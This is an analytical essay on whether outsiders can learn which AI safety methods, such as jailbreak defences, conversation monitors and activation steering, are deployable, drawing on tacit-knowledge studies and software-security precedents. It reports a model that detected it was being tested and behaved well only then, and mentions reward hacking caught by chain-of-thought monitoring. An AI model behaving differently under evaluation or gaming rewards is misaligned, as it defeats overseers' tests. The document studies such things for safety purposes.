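# Can Outsiders Learn Which AI Safety Methods Are Deployable? Tacit and Written Knowledge

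## What makes a safety method deployable, and why knowledge of it may stay unwritten

AI safety methods are techniques for keeping an AI model from doing harm. Some train the model to decline dangerous requests, some filter users' messages and the model's replies, and some monitor the model's internal workings for signs of trouble. Many methods that work in a paper are never used in a product. A frontier developer (a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI that trains and serves the most capable models) may find that a method costs too much, blocks too many harmless requests, or would take too much engineering to fit into production, the live system that answers users. A method is deployable if it avoids these problems. Deployability knowledge is knowing beforehand which methods will avoid them, and why. People disagree about whether outside researchers, who do safety work but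 don't work for a frontier developer, can get this knowledge.

A defence can look successful in a paper and still make a model impossible to sell. Self-Defend, for example, makes a model reflect on a request before answering, so as to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it and ten other defences on six small open models. On one of them, Mistral-7B, Self-Defend cut the share of unsafe requests that the model accepted from 28% to 1%. But the defended model also flatly refused 67.7% of a set of ordinary, safe questions from real users, compared with 2.0% without the defence, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 55% to 1%.

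On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence, Self-Defend, looks almost reasonable. Accepted unsafe requests fall from 7.5% to 1.5%, flat refusals of ordinary questions rise only from 1.6% to 4.4%, and the mathematics score holds steady. Whether Self-Defend is deployable therefore depends on the model, so a reader can't look up the answer even in a careful study of that question. All six models studied here are also far smaller than frontier developers' best commercial models.

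### Four tests for adoption

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. His group has also begun building tools for the models that Google's customers use. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about a method's effectiveness, side effects, running cost and implementation cost.

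In Nanda's account, an effective method has to solve the problem, and the problem has to be one the company cares about. The perplexity filter, an early defence that flags text with an improbable sequence of words or characters, does badly on the second condition. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, note that it works only against attacks that add an unreadable string to the prompt. It made almost no difference against the plainly worded unsafe requests that Zhang and colleagues used. Mistral accepted 27.5% of them with the filter and 28% without it, so the filter is of little use to a developer whose attackers write in ordinary English.

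By side effects Nanda means damage to normal use. His example is a monitor that reads a prompt, decides that the user is attempting a cybercrime and shuts the conversation down. Such a monitor must hardly ever fire on normal traffic, and he says that researchers often don't check this in their papers. Wang and colleagues found the same habit across the guardrail literature. Most evaluations count the attacks a guardrail stops, and many leave out the delay it adds and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. (The share of harmful inputs it misses is the false negative rate.)

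Even a study of side effects can misjudge whether a method is deployable. Zhang and colleagues recommend the perplexity filter as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because it adds little overhead and leaves test scores intact. But in their own refusal results, the filter rejected between 42% and 45% of ordinary questions on each of the six models, which would soon drive users away.

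A method's running cost is what it adds to the cost of serving the model. Nanda rates new fine-tuning data as nearly free and a second large language model that reads every query as expensive. SmoothLLM, a defence that puts several altered copies of each prompt through the model, is also expensive. On Llama, it raised both response time and energy use by more than 400%. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, warns that a defence requiring ten times the computation may not be feasible when much lighter methods exist. Several of the defences it tested were so expensive to run that the researchers had to cut down their test data.

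Nanda says people often forget how hard a method can be to implement, and he illustrates this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model whose internal state researchers had altered so that it became obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose someone found the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini, Google's model, and wanted to strengthen it in the same way. This would add very little computation, but an engineer would have to change the middle of a series of matrix multiplications that other engineers have tuned for speed. Other teams that serve their models from the same code would have to work out whether the change affects them, and some would resist merely because it might. A new model architecture would also involve the people who run pretraining. A classifier that processes only the finished text is much easier to add and meets less resistance.

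Nanda has also found that colleagues accept finished code, or a small addition to something already running, far more readily than a request for their time. This is partly why he looks for methods that somebody in the company already wants for an everyday purpose. Once the everyday version is running, adding a variant that matters for safety is a small change.

An outside researcher can measure a safety method's effectiveness, side effects and computational overhead, at least on an open model. Wang and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that measures successful attacks, harmless prompts blocked, seconds of delay and memory used. It doesn't count the teams that must agree to a change in shared code. An experiment on an open model can't supply that number, because it depends on how a particular company has organized its software and its people.

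### Why a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

The side-effects test is harder to pass than it sounds, because harmful conversations are rare. In an invented example, a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Conversations a day | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
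| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Of roughly 100,900 flags, 900 are right, which is under 1%. The general formula, with b for the share of conversations that are harmful, d for the share of those that the monitor catches and f for its false positive rate, is:

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, f largely determines what share of flags are correct. Even if a detector caught every harmful conversation, just under 1% of its flags would be correct at the same false positive rate. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut false positives by a factor of about 110, to nine in every million harmless conversations.

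A typical laboratory test would not reveal this problem. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same monitor would produce about 900 correct flags and one false one. A test of that size also could not confirm the better monitor's low rate of false flags. By a standard rule of thumb, zero false flags among n harmless examples shows only that the true rate is probably below 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of nine in a million therefore requires about 330,000 harmless conversations that resemble real traffic.

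Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits its performance. An outsider may not know the right value of b. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to foresee unethical actions, uses 8%, a figure for malicious user queries that is the nearest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. The invented monitor passes easily at a base rate of 8%, with nearly 99% of its flags correct, but falls far short of the 70% requirement at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

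Developers are not sure of b either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations raising concern about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement noticeably change the reported figures.

What happens after a flag matters as much as the number of flags. If every flag ends a conversation, the hypothetical monitor wrongly cuts off 100,000 people a day, which few companies would accept. The same false positive rate may be tolerable if a flag only sends the conversation to a slower, more expensive and more accurate classifier, because that classifier would read only about one conversation in a thousand. This arrangement is known as a cascade.

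### Knowledge that does not reach the page

Anyone can learn that arithmetic from a page, so it is codified knowledge, meaning text, numbers, code or tools that others can use without meeting the author. Whether the rest of deployability knowledge can also be codified depends on how much of what people know can be put into words, an older question in philosophy and sociology. Michael Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a completely wrong theory of how she does it. A medical student can memorise a disease's symptoms from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose it until he has practised at the bedside. Polanyi's best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell".

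Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A person doing something skilfully attends to the whole and relies on many particulars without attending to them. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Successful teaching doesn't prove that the teacher put all the knowledge into words. Polanyi argues that a teacher's instructions leave a gap, which pupils close by their own intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell them.

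Polanyi thought the line between tacit and explicit knowledge could move. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, though never the whole knack. He also thought the line was blurred. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that explicit knowledge must itself be tacitly understood and applied. Even if a developer published a complete checklist for safety methods, readers would still need judgement to use it.

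The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, applied the idea to laboratory work. A team at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals rang for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Western laboratories could not reproduce the result, and some doubted it. A group in Glasgow reproduced it in June 1999, after a visit to Moscow and two return visits by a Russian experimenter. Collins identified five kinds of knowledge missing from the publications that the visits had passed on. He calls all five tacit in a broad sense, but it helps to reserve the word for knowledge that its holder uses but has not put into words.

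This report uses a separate term, withheld knowledge, for concealed knowledge. The holder could write it down but doesn't, because it is a trick of the trade or, in Collins's version, because the journal lacks the space. A developer's exact threshold for blocking a request would be an example, since the company has reason to hide it from people who want to stay just below it. The remedy is permission, through publication, a legal duty to disclose, or access under a confidentiality agreement.

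Other knowledge goes unsaid because nobody thinks to mention it. Collins calls this mismatched salience. An experiment has countless variables, the expert doesn't realise which ones the newcomer needs to hear about, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. The Russians hung their crystals on very short threads, which made it easier to keep the thread from draining energy out of the crystal, while Glasgow used long ones. A diagram in the Russians' book did show a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. Among safety methods, the check on normal traffic is a good example. A product team may think it too obvious to mention, while a researcher who has only worked with attack datasets may never think of it. A conversation is enough to pass on this kind of knowledge, which can then go on a checklist. Nanda explained the four tests in a few minutes because an interviewer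 asked, so at least that part of deployability knowledge could always be put into words.

Ostensive knowledge, by contrast, has to be shown. The Moscow team had published that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and even suggested pork fat, but there were no words for how much to use. One of the Glasgow experimenters could look at the band of grease a thread had left on the crystal and judge that there had been slightly too little. The nearest equivalent in a safety team might be the boundary between a justified refusal and an irritating one. A written policy can tell reviewers to refuse working instructions and allow general explanation, yet two people who have read it may disagree about the same conversation until they have gone through many cases together. Publishing the cases with the policy would convey some of this knowledge, and sitting next to an experienced reviewer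 would convey more.

Interviews cannot uncover unrecognised knowledge, because its holders do not know they have it. They do something in a way that matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either side noticing. Collins places some of the lore about threads, clamps and grease partly in this category. The Russian visitor sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and learned by trial and error that only some people's skin worked. Their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

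A monitor might keep a low false positive rate because its team retrains it every month on new conversations, a chore that no one regards as part of the method. If another company copies the published design without the retraining, its monitor will get worse as users' habits move away from the training data, a problem called distribution shift. People discover such knowledge when a copy fails and they patiently compare the two set-ups.

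Collins's last kind, uncognised knowledge, comes closest to Polanyi's cyclist. His example is the way people form acceptable sentences in their own language without knowing how they do it. They acquire the ability only by living and working among others who have it. A senior engineer may have similar knowledge if she senses that a proposal will cause trouble in the serving system and is right more often than her stated reasons would justify. Others can learn this only through long practice beside her. Collins leaves open whether science will one day explain these abilities.

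Collins also found that none of this kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of their science. Safety researchers inside and outside frontier developers likewise share much of their training and many of their tools, so what outsiders lack may mostly be of the milder kinds. This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from a single case in experimental physics. Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes "relational" tacit knowledge, which someone could describe with effort, from bodily skills that no one can describe. Thresholds, unmentioned checks and monthly chores are all things someone could describe.

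His list leaves out knowledge that people can state and would gladly share, but that goes out of date before anyone can read it. PriorityGoal, a defence that instructs the model about its priorities, shows how that could happen. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 18% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model, but raised it from 7.5% to almost 26% on Llama. If a developer replaced a model resembling the DeepSeek one with a model resembling Llama, the defence's effect would reverse, and a paper reporting the old result would mislead anyone who relied on it. Publishing faster helps a little. Staying in contact with the developer helps more, as does publishing the test procedure with the result, because the procedure can still be used after the model is replaced.

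A paper or a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards) may lack something the reader needs because the knowledge is secret, tacit or merely unmentioned. These cases look alike from outside, and choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort. A visiting researcher who spends a year at the company will learn the blocking threshold, but she can't share it outside if it is secret. A law that compels disclosure won't reveal a habit that the engineers have never noticed. Asking the developer directly is an easy way to start telling the cases apart. The developer will decline to answer if the knowledge is secret and answer at once if it was merely unmentioned. If the knowledge is tacit, an expert will probably give an answer that sounds complete but doesn't work when someone else tries it.

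For that last situation, Collins proposes that experimenters report how many months and failed runs the first success took, and how many attempts it still takes now. A developer could do the same for a monitor, reporting how many versions it tried and how long it took to fit the one it kept into production. These figures would not transfer the skill, but they would help an outsider whose first attempt has failed decide whether to give up or keep going. The Glasgow group learned this only by watching their visitor vary his set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a reading. Collins concedes that such an admission looks like weakness under the present customs of scientific writing.

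## The view that it is learned only inside frontier developers

Nanda makes the clearest case that insiders have an advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that his team was much better placed than anyone outside Google DeepMind to get a safety technique into Gemini. The team has a good picture of what the people responsible for Gemini care about and knows which evaluations they look at, some of which aren't public. It can also work directly with the models and write the code.

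He therefore gives outsiders a more modest goal than deployment, which is to produce work convincing enough that a developer's safety team will spend its own time gathering the remaining evidence. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that a researcher who doesn't understand a company's constraints may develop a brilliant technique in a form that the company will find very hard to use.

Nanda thinks Redwood Research and METR, two independent safety organisations, understand developers well because they talk to the developers' staff throughout a project, so he does not claim that only insiders can know any of this. Someone who does claim it would have to answer that these organisations are relying on insiders' judgement. Redwood, for example, learns what insiders think of the present method but has to ask them again about the next one.

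### A tiny calculation in an awkward place

Nanda's example of altering Gemini's internal state, a technique called steering, shows what an outsider might fail to see. A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, its state at each token (a word or piece of a word) is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers look for another list, v, that represents a concept. They can record the model's state on prompts that involve the concept and on prompts that don't, then subtract one from the other. For Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the state down into many separate concepts. To strengthen the concept while the model runs, researchers replace h with

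h + αv

where α sets the strength. The remaining layers then carry on from the altered state.

Steering adds negligible arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and a state of 10,000 numbers. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 200 billion. Steering at one layer takes 10,000 additions, or one for every 20 million operations the model already performs.

On an open model, a researcher can do this with a few lines of code that interrupt the model after a chosen layer, add the vector and let it continue. The experiment still works if the model runs at half speed. But production code has to be fast, and its engineers often merge several steps into one to save the time spent storing results in between. The numbers that steering needs to change may then never be stored where new code can easily reach them. Splitting the merged step could add far more time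 than the additions themselves. The system also processes many users' requests together, so if only some of them need steering, the code must keep track of which. Whoever adds steering must also persuade the other teams that share the code.

Steering has already been useful inside a developer, in a case where none of these difficulties arose. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour because it had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its internal states on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference as the model ran, it no longer seemed to detect that it was in a test, and the researchers could resume looking for misalignment.

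This is essentially the same calculation that would cause so much trouble in Gemini's serving code, but a laboratory test has no customers waiting for a reply, and few other teams have to agree to it. An outsider who read about Anthropic's success and concluded that steering was ready for production would be making the sort of mistake Nanda has in mind.

### Allies, timing and engineers

Nanda used to assume that large companies already did everything that made money and allowed nothing that didn't. He now thinks this was badly wrong. Companies generally don't employ people to look for missed improvements across the whole organisation, so a useful safety measure can go unused for years even though nobody objects to it. Whether it is deployed then depends partly on whether anyone inside the company takes it up, which no benchmark can measure.

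This is another reason for him to look for methods that colleagues already want. One of his examples is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Product teams have a commercial reason to want this because it can catch reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Running the monitor gives the safety team data and a chance to make monitoring cheaper.

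A method's chance of being deployed also depends on timing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability at which the company intends to have safeguards ready. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the early warning for cyberattacks, Nanda says, people became much more interested in preparing safeguards. A method that had no sponsor before such a warning might easily gain one afterwards. Outsiders can read the framework and prepare for its thresholds, but they don't usually know when an unreleased model is about to reach one.

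Employees of a frontier developer don't automatically gain this knowledge. Nanda says a few senior people deal with the rest of Google DeepMind on safety, and most of their colleagues contribute by giving them good research and working code. Wiblin told him that Beth Barnes of METR thought many technical people had joined AI companies hoping to influence big decisions without having the skills to do so. Nanda saw some truth in that. A junior employee who never deals with the serving team may know less about what it will accept than an outsider who often talks to someone who deals with that team.

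The engineering skill is harder to pick up from conversation. Nanda means the ability to work in a codebase that hundreds of people have worked on and nobody can hold in their head, which requires knowing when to dig into other people's code and when to trust it. He thinks this is much harder to learn without working at "that kind of tech company", though a sufficiently good researcher can get by without it.

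But plenty of tech companies with huge codebases don't build frontier models. Vikrant Varma, who runs a small team of engineers who speed up safety research at Google DeepMind, asked Nanda to tell listeners, especially those already at Google, that a fast engineer who handles complicated software well could make a big difference there without knowing any machine learning. His appeal makes sense only if people can learn that skill outside AI research. Nanda also said that coding agents had improved a lot, although he expected the more senior engineering skills to take longer to automate. Agents have become far more capable since then, so this part of the insider's advantage has probably shrunk, though an outsider's agent still can't read Google's private code.

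### The laser that nobody could build from the journals

Nanda's testimony explains why outsiders might fail, but it doesn't show that they fail because they lack knowledge. The best-known evidence that a lack of knowledge can cause such failures comes from physics. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded.

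Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

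Collins gave a simple example of what the articles left out in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance, meaning it resisted rapid changes in current. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, but those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Once someone understood the problem, they could explain it in a sentence.

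Experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that sharing this news could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. An AI developer's staff may be passing on similarly mistaken beliefs about what their serving system can't tolerate, and an outsider who accepts them all will give up on some methods too early.

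### Bombs built from other people's plans

The weapons designers interviewed by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a stronger claim than Nanda does. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, because later engineers would have to reinvent much of the bomb even if they had the documents.

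A version of the study appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The two men spoke to nearly 50 current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The laboratory members had vast codified knowledge, including well-established physics and simulation programs of up to a million lines. But they regarded the programs as approximations, and thought a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. They also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which designs would work and which parts of the programs to trust. One said that a new designer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't, because "it's too dynamic".

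Nanda's "good model" of what the Gemini team cares about may be knowledge of this sort. Weapons designers acquired judgement by making proposals, having senior colleagues criticise them, and seeing how the accepted ones performed in tests. Someone who has taken ten safety methods to a serving team has learned in a similar way.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy a nuclear bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American design. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, and had to repeat the original project's calculations and experiments. Britain had Fuchs himself and other Los Alamos veterans, and took five years. These times are weak evidence about design skill, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium.

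The designers' testimony also has a weakness, which the two sociologists acknowledge. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that people can learn their craft only through tests is a good argument against a ban. But colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, argues more generally that disputes about the content and importance of such knowledge tend to follow the interests of the people involved. Nanda's account also calls for some caution, because he was describing the value of his own team.

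The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much personal contact with an earlier successful team, and their first tests seem to have worked. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts a secret American experiment in which three physicists, new to weapons and restricted to unclassified material, set out to produce a credible design. They succeeded, but a design still has to be built, and national programmes had most of their trouble with the engineering. Lack of experience made bomb-building slow and expensive for outsiders, but didn't prevent it.

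### How knowing a company differs from knowing a laser

The comparison with AI safety is loose. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, count the bodily skill of building and handling equipment among the crucial kinds of tacit knowledge in scientific disputes. Knowing that four teams share a piece of serving code, or that one of them won't accept any further delay, takes no such skill. Those are facts about a company that an employee could type out in an afternoon. Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, a review of how researchers have used the term, objects that some of them apply it to things people know quite explicitly. Calling everything Nanda's team knows tacit would invite the same objection.

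Another difference helps the insider's case. Physics is the same everywhere, so a Soviet team with enough money could find out for itself how plutonium behaves. Facts about Google's serving code are much easier to put into words than a feel for machining, but outsiders can learn them only by being told.

### What remains after the interview

The obvious objection to the insider's view is that Nanda explained his four tests in a public interview, so anyone can now apply them. The interview also made public some of what he presented as inside knowledge. His first example of such knowledge was that his team checks how often a monitor fires on harmless prompts, and every listener now knows to do the same.

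Nanda still has his other advantages over outsiders after the interview, but not all of them are knowledge. Google's private evaluations are knowledge that it withholds, while direct access to the models and the ability to change the code come with his job. An outsider who knew everything Nanda knows would still need somebody at Google to accept a change to the code.

A general list conveys little of his sense of what the Gemini team cares about, which is the remaining part of his knowledge. Suppose two monitors catch harm equally well. One adds 1% to the cost of serving a model and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. The other adds 5% and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Someone who has heard the four tests knows that cost and false alarms both matter, but not how much extra cost the company would accept to avoid a false alarm. An insider may know which monitor the company would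 choose because she has watched similar decisions. Her knowledge is tacit only if she keeps choosing correctly but can't state a rule that lets others do the same.

An interview is also a poor way to learn things one doesn't know to ask about. Some of the scientists in Collins's laser study answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing more. One said that he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An open interviewee can leave gaps too. Wiblin asked Nanda what he had learned about building things for real users and got a useful general answer, but Wiblin could hardly have asked about a bottleneck in Google's serving code that he had never heard of.

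Nanda's team, though inside a frontier developer, also couldn't always tell in advance what would be useful. Nanda says they spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and didn't learn much in the first half of the year, when they were measuring how well the technique could reconstruct a model's internal state. They made progress when they tried it on practical tasks. It was good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler methods beat it at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. An outsider with an open model could have run that kind of comparison. Inside experience seems to matter more for judging whether a company will adopt a technique than for judging whether the technique works.

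An experiment could test how much insiders know beyond what they can say. Insiders and outsiders who have studied the four tests would consider the same proposed methods, predict which ones a developer will adopt, and give their reasons. If the insiders did much better, and the outsiders still couldn't match them on new proposals after reading their reasons, that would be good evidence of tacit knowledge. Neither group should work at that developer, because insiders can make their own predictions come true by pushing for the methods they favour. Choosing a developer where they don't work would also show how much of what people learn at one company still holds at another.

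## The view that it can be written down

If most of what people learn at one developer also holds at another, somebody could write it down once, and others could learn it without working at a developer. People who think this is possible can point out that Nanda's list is short. Any company that serves a language model has to pay for computing time, keep users from getting annoyed and leaving, and avoid rebuilding its serving code for every new idea. These pressures are much the same at Google and OpenAI, and engineers can measure most of them.

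A developer could therefore publish a specification. A hypothetical one might require a monitor that catches 90% of a given set of attacks, wrongly flags at most one in 100,000 harmless conversations, adds no more than 2% to the computation, delays a reply by no more than 50 milliseconds and reads only finished text. An outside researcher would only need a way to test her monitor against these figures, and wouldn't need to know why the company chose them.

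Even an insider's feel for trade-offs might fit into a specification. Take again the two monitors that catch harm equally well. The cheap one adds 1% to the cost of serving and wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations in 100,000, and the accurate one adds 5% and flags one. Let c be the percentage a monitor adds to the cost, and f the number of harmless conversations it wrongly flags in every 100,000. A company with steady preferences would choose the monitor with the lowest value of

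c + wf

where w is the extra cost, in percentage points, that the company would accept to spare one harmless conversation in every 100,000. The cheap monitor scores 1 + 10w and the accurate one 5 + w, so they tie when w is 4/9, or about 0.44. Anyone who knew w could predict the choice. An insider who had never heard of w could still reveal it through her past decisions, and a researcher with enough of those decisions could estimate it. The method fails if her preferences are too irregular for any such formula, which is roughly what believers in tacit knowledge expect.

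### Knowledge that nobody has paid to write down

The general argument comes from economics. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) objected that economists had come to call knowledge tacit whenever they found it unwritten, without asking whether anyone could have written it down. Writing costs money because somebody has to find the words, test whether readers understand them, and keep the text up to date. If the people who would bear that cost would gain too little from it, the knowledge stays unwritten, however easy it would be to explain.

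Suppose a guide to a company's serving constraints would take an engineer 20 days to write and would save each reader two days. Five newcomers a year need it, and it goes out of date after a year. The guide would save the company only 10 days, so nobody writes it. It would also save a hundred outside researchers 200 days in total, but the company doesn't count those. An observer who finds no guide may conclude that the knowledge can't be written down, when the company didn't write it down because most of the benefit would go to outsiders.

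Cowan and his co-authors also described a "displaced codebook", a text that the members of a group may once have learned from but have since absorbed and no longer consult. A visitor sees them agree without a manual and takes their knowledge to be tacit. At an AI developer, engineers might turn down a proposal seemingly by instinct when the reason is in a design document they all read two years ago. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* later used the economists' framework to describe the range of knowledge between what nobody can articulate and what is fully codified.

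The economists' argument is hard to refute, because one can always claim that missing text wasn't worth writing. The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook because the subject was "too dynamic" may have meant that the knowledge was tacit, or only that the book would need constant revision. But the economists' view does predict that usable text should appear when an organisation acquires a good reason to write its constraints down.

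### What software security wrote down

Microsoft had such a reason in 2011, when it wanted outsiders to design defences for Windows. Programs written in C and C++ often contain bugs that let an attacker overwrite parts of memory and take control. For decades researchers had proposed protections, most of which add checks while the program runs, but software companies had ignored most of them.

Microsoft offered $200,000 for the best new defence in a contest called the BlueHat Prize. Moussouris (2011), presenting the contest, listed the practical requirements on a single slide. Overhead had to be low, "e.g. CPU and memory cost no more than 5%". The defence could not break existing applications or make Windows harder to use, and it had to be reasonable to develop, test and deploy. Practicality counted for 30% of the score, resistance to being bypassed for another 30%, and impact on current attacks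 for 40%.

Microsoft received 20 entries, and its security engineers judged them by those criteria (Microsoft, 2012). Vasilis Pappas won the top prize for kBouncer, a defence against attacks that string together fragments of a program's own code (Moussouris, 2012). Ivan Fratric came second with ROPGuard, and Microsoft built checks based on it into a preview of its free security toolkit that year. Fratric, an outsider, had designed something usable from a page of requirements, though he could also draw on plenty of other published work on Windows.

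Academics also worked out the limits for themselves. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, from universities in the United States and China, compared published defences with those in use. They concluded that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption, and noted that some people put the limit at 5%, citing the BlueHat rules. Some of the defences they compared appear below.

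| Defence | What it does | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cookies | Places a secret value in memory and checks that nothing has overwritten it | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, libraries only | Loads shared code at unpredictable addresses | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of the addresses that functions return to | 5% | 12% | No |
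| Address randomisation, whole program, 32-bit | Does the same for the main program | 10% | 26% | No |
| WIT | Restricts which data each instruction may write to | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, original version | Restricts where the program may jump | 16% | 45% | No |
| SoftBound | Checks that every pointer stays within its bounds | 67% | 150% | No |

Address randomisation is the most persuasive case. Most Linux distributions adopted the part that caused no slowdown and left out the part that slowed programs by 10%, so the same people accepted or rejected parts of the same idea according to how much they slowed programs. The rest of the comparison is less helpful for finding the limit. Every defence in use had an average slowdown near zero, and the smallest slowdown among the unused ones was 5%, so the true limit could be well under 10%. The measurements also came from different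 developers using different set-ups, and Szekeres and colleagues called them rough estimates.

Low overhead did not guarantee adoption either. They considered the overhead of WIT and control-flow integrity low, and attributed the failure of both to compatibility problems. The strict versions of these defences have to analyse all of a program's code together to decide what the program may do. That works for an operating-system kernel built as one piece, but ordinary applications use libraries that other people compile separately and update on their own schedule. Nanda's worry about teams that share serving code is similar, and in the case of these defences academics had identified the problem and explained it in print.

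Microsoft (2015) set out much more detailed criteria for a later bounty programme. It judged defences on robustness, performance, compatibility, agility (how easily Microsoft could change the defence later) and adoptability, which covered engineering cost and the burden on developers and system operators. Apart from agility, these are close to Nanda's four tests, though another company drew them up for another kind of product, which is decent evidence that the list is short and general. But Microsoft no longer set a single allowed percentage for performance, saying that it could not reduce its needs to one. It looked instead at standard benchmarks, processor time, elapsed time and several kinds of memory use, in the setting where the defence would run.

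The tolerable number of false alarms varied even more. Microsoft wanted none, and ruled out any defence based on rules of thumb that might misfire, since a misfire could break a customer's program. Coverity, a company that turned an academic bug-finding tool into a commercial product, could live with many. Its tool lists suspected errors in source code for programmers to check. Coverity's developers found that trouble began when more than 30% of these reports were wrong, because people started to ignore the tool, and they aimed for under 20% in their established checks. (These figures are shares of the warnings, not false positive rates.)

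Coverity's developers had also learned things a researcher would be unlikely to guess. If the first few reports were false, people dismissed the whole tool. Customers wanted nearly the same list of bugs after every upgrade, even when the new version was better, so the company tried to keep changes under 5% per release and gave up analyses that relied on randomness. For years it left out checks for one difficult class of error because users couldn't follow the explanations. The developers learned all this by selling to companies, but a student can now learn it by reading for an afternoon.

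The precedent is weaker for AI because an outside safety researcher can't install Gemini's serving system, whereas anyone entering the BlueHat Prize could install Windows and time a browser with and without the new defence. A published limit of 2% would help the researcher choose between designs, but she would need the developer, or a realistic public copy of the system, to find out whether her design met it.

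### What frontier developers have published

In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, tries to describe the industry's safety measures. The 23-page report covers measures ranging from filtering training data to checking users' identities. The most useful part for deployability compares ways of detecting harmful use.

A developer can prompt a language model to act as a classifier, which is easy to set up but adds computation and delay with every input. A dedicated classifier takes longer to build, but it usually needs less computation to run and can check a reply while the main model is still writing it. Activation probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal numerical states, need even less. The Frontier Model Forum warns that probes generally need retraining for each new model version and may perform poorly on complex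 real cases. Their accuracy also depends on which layers they read and on how the developer combines their scores across a reply.

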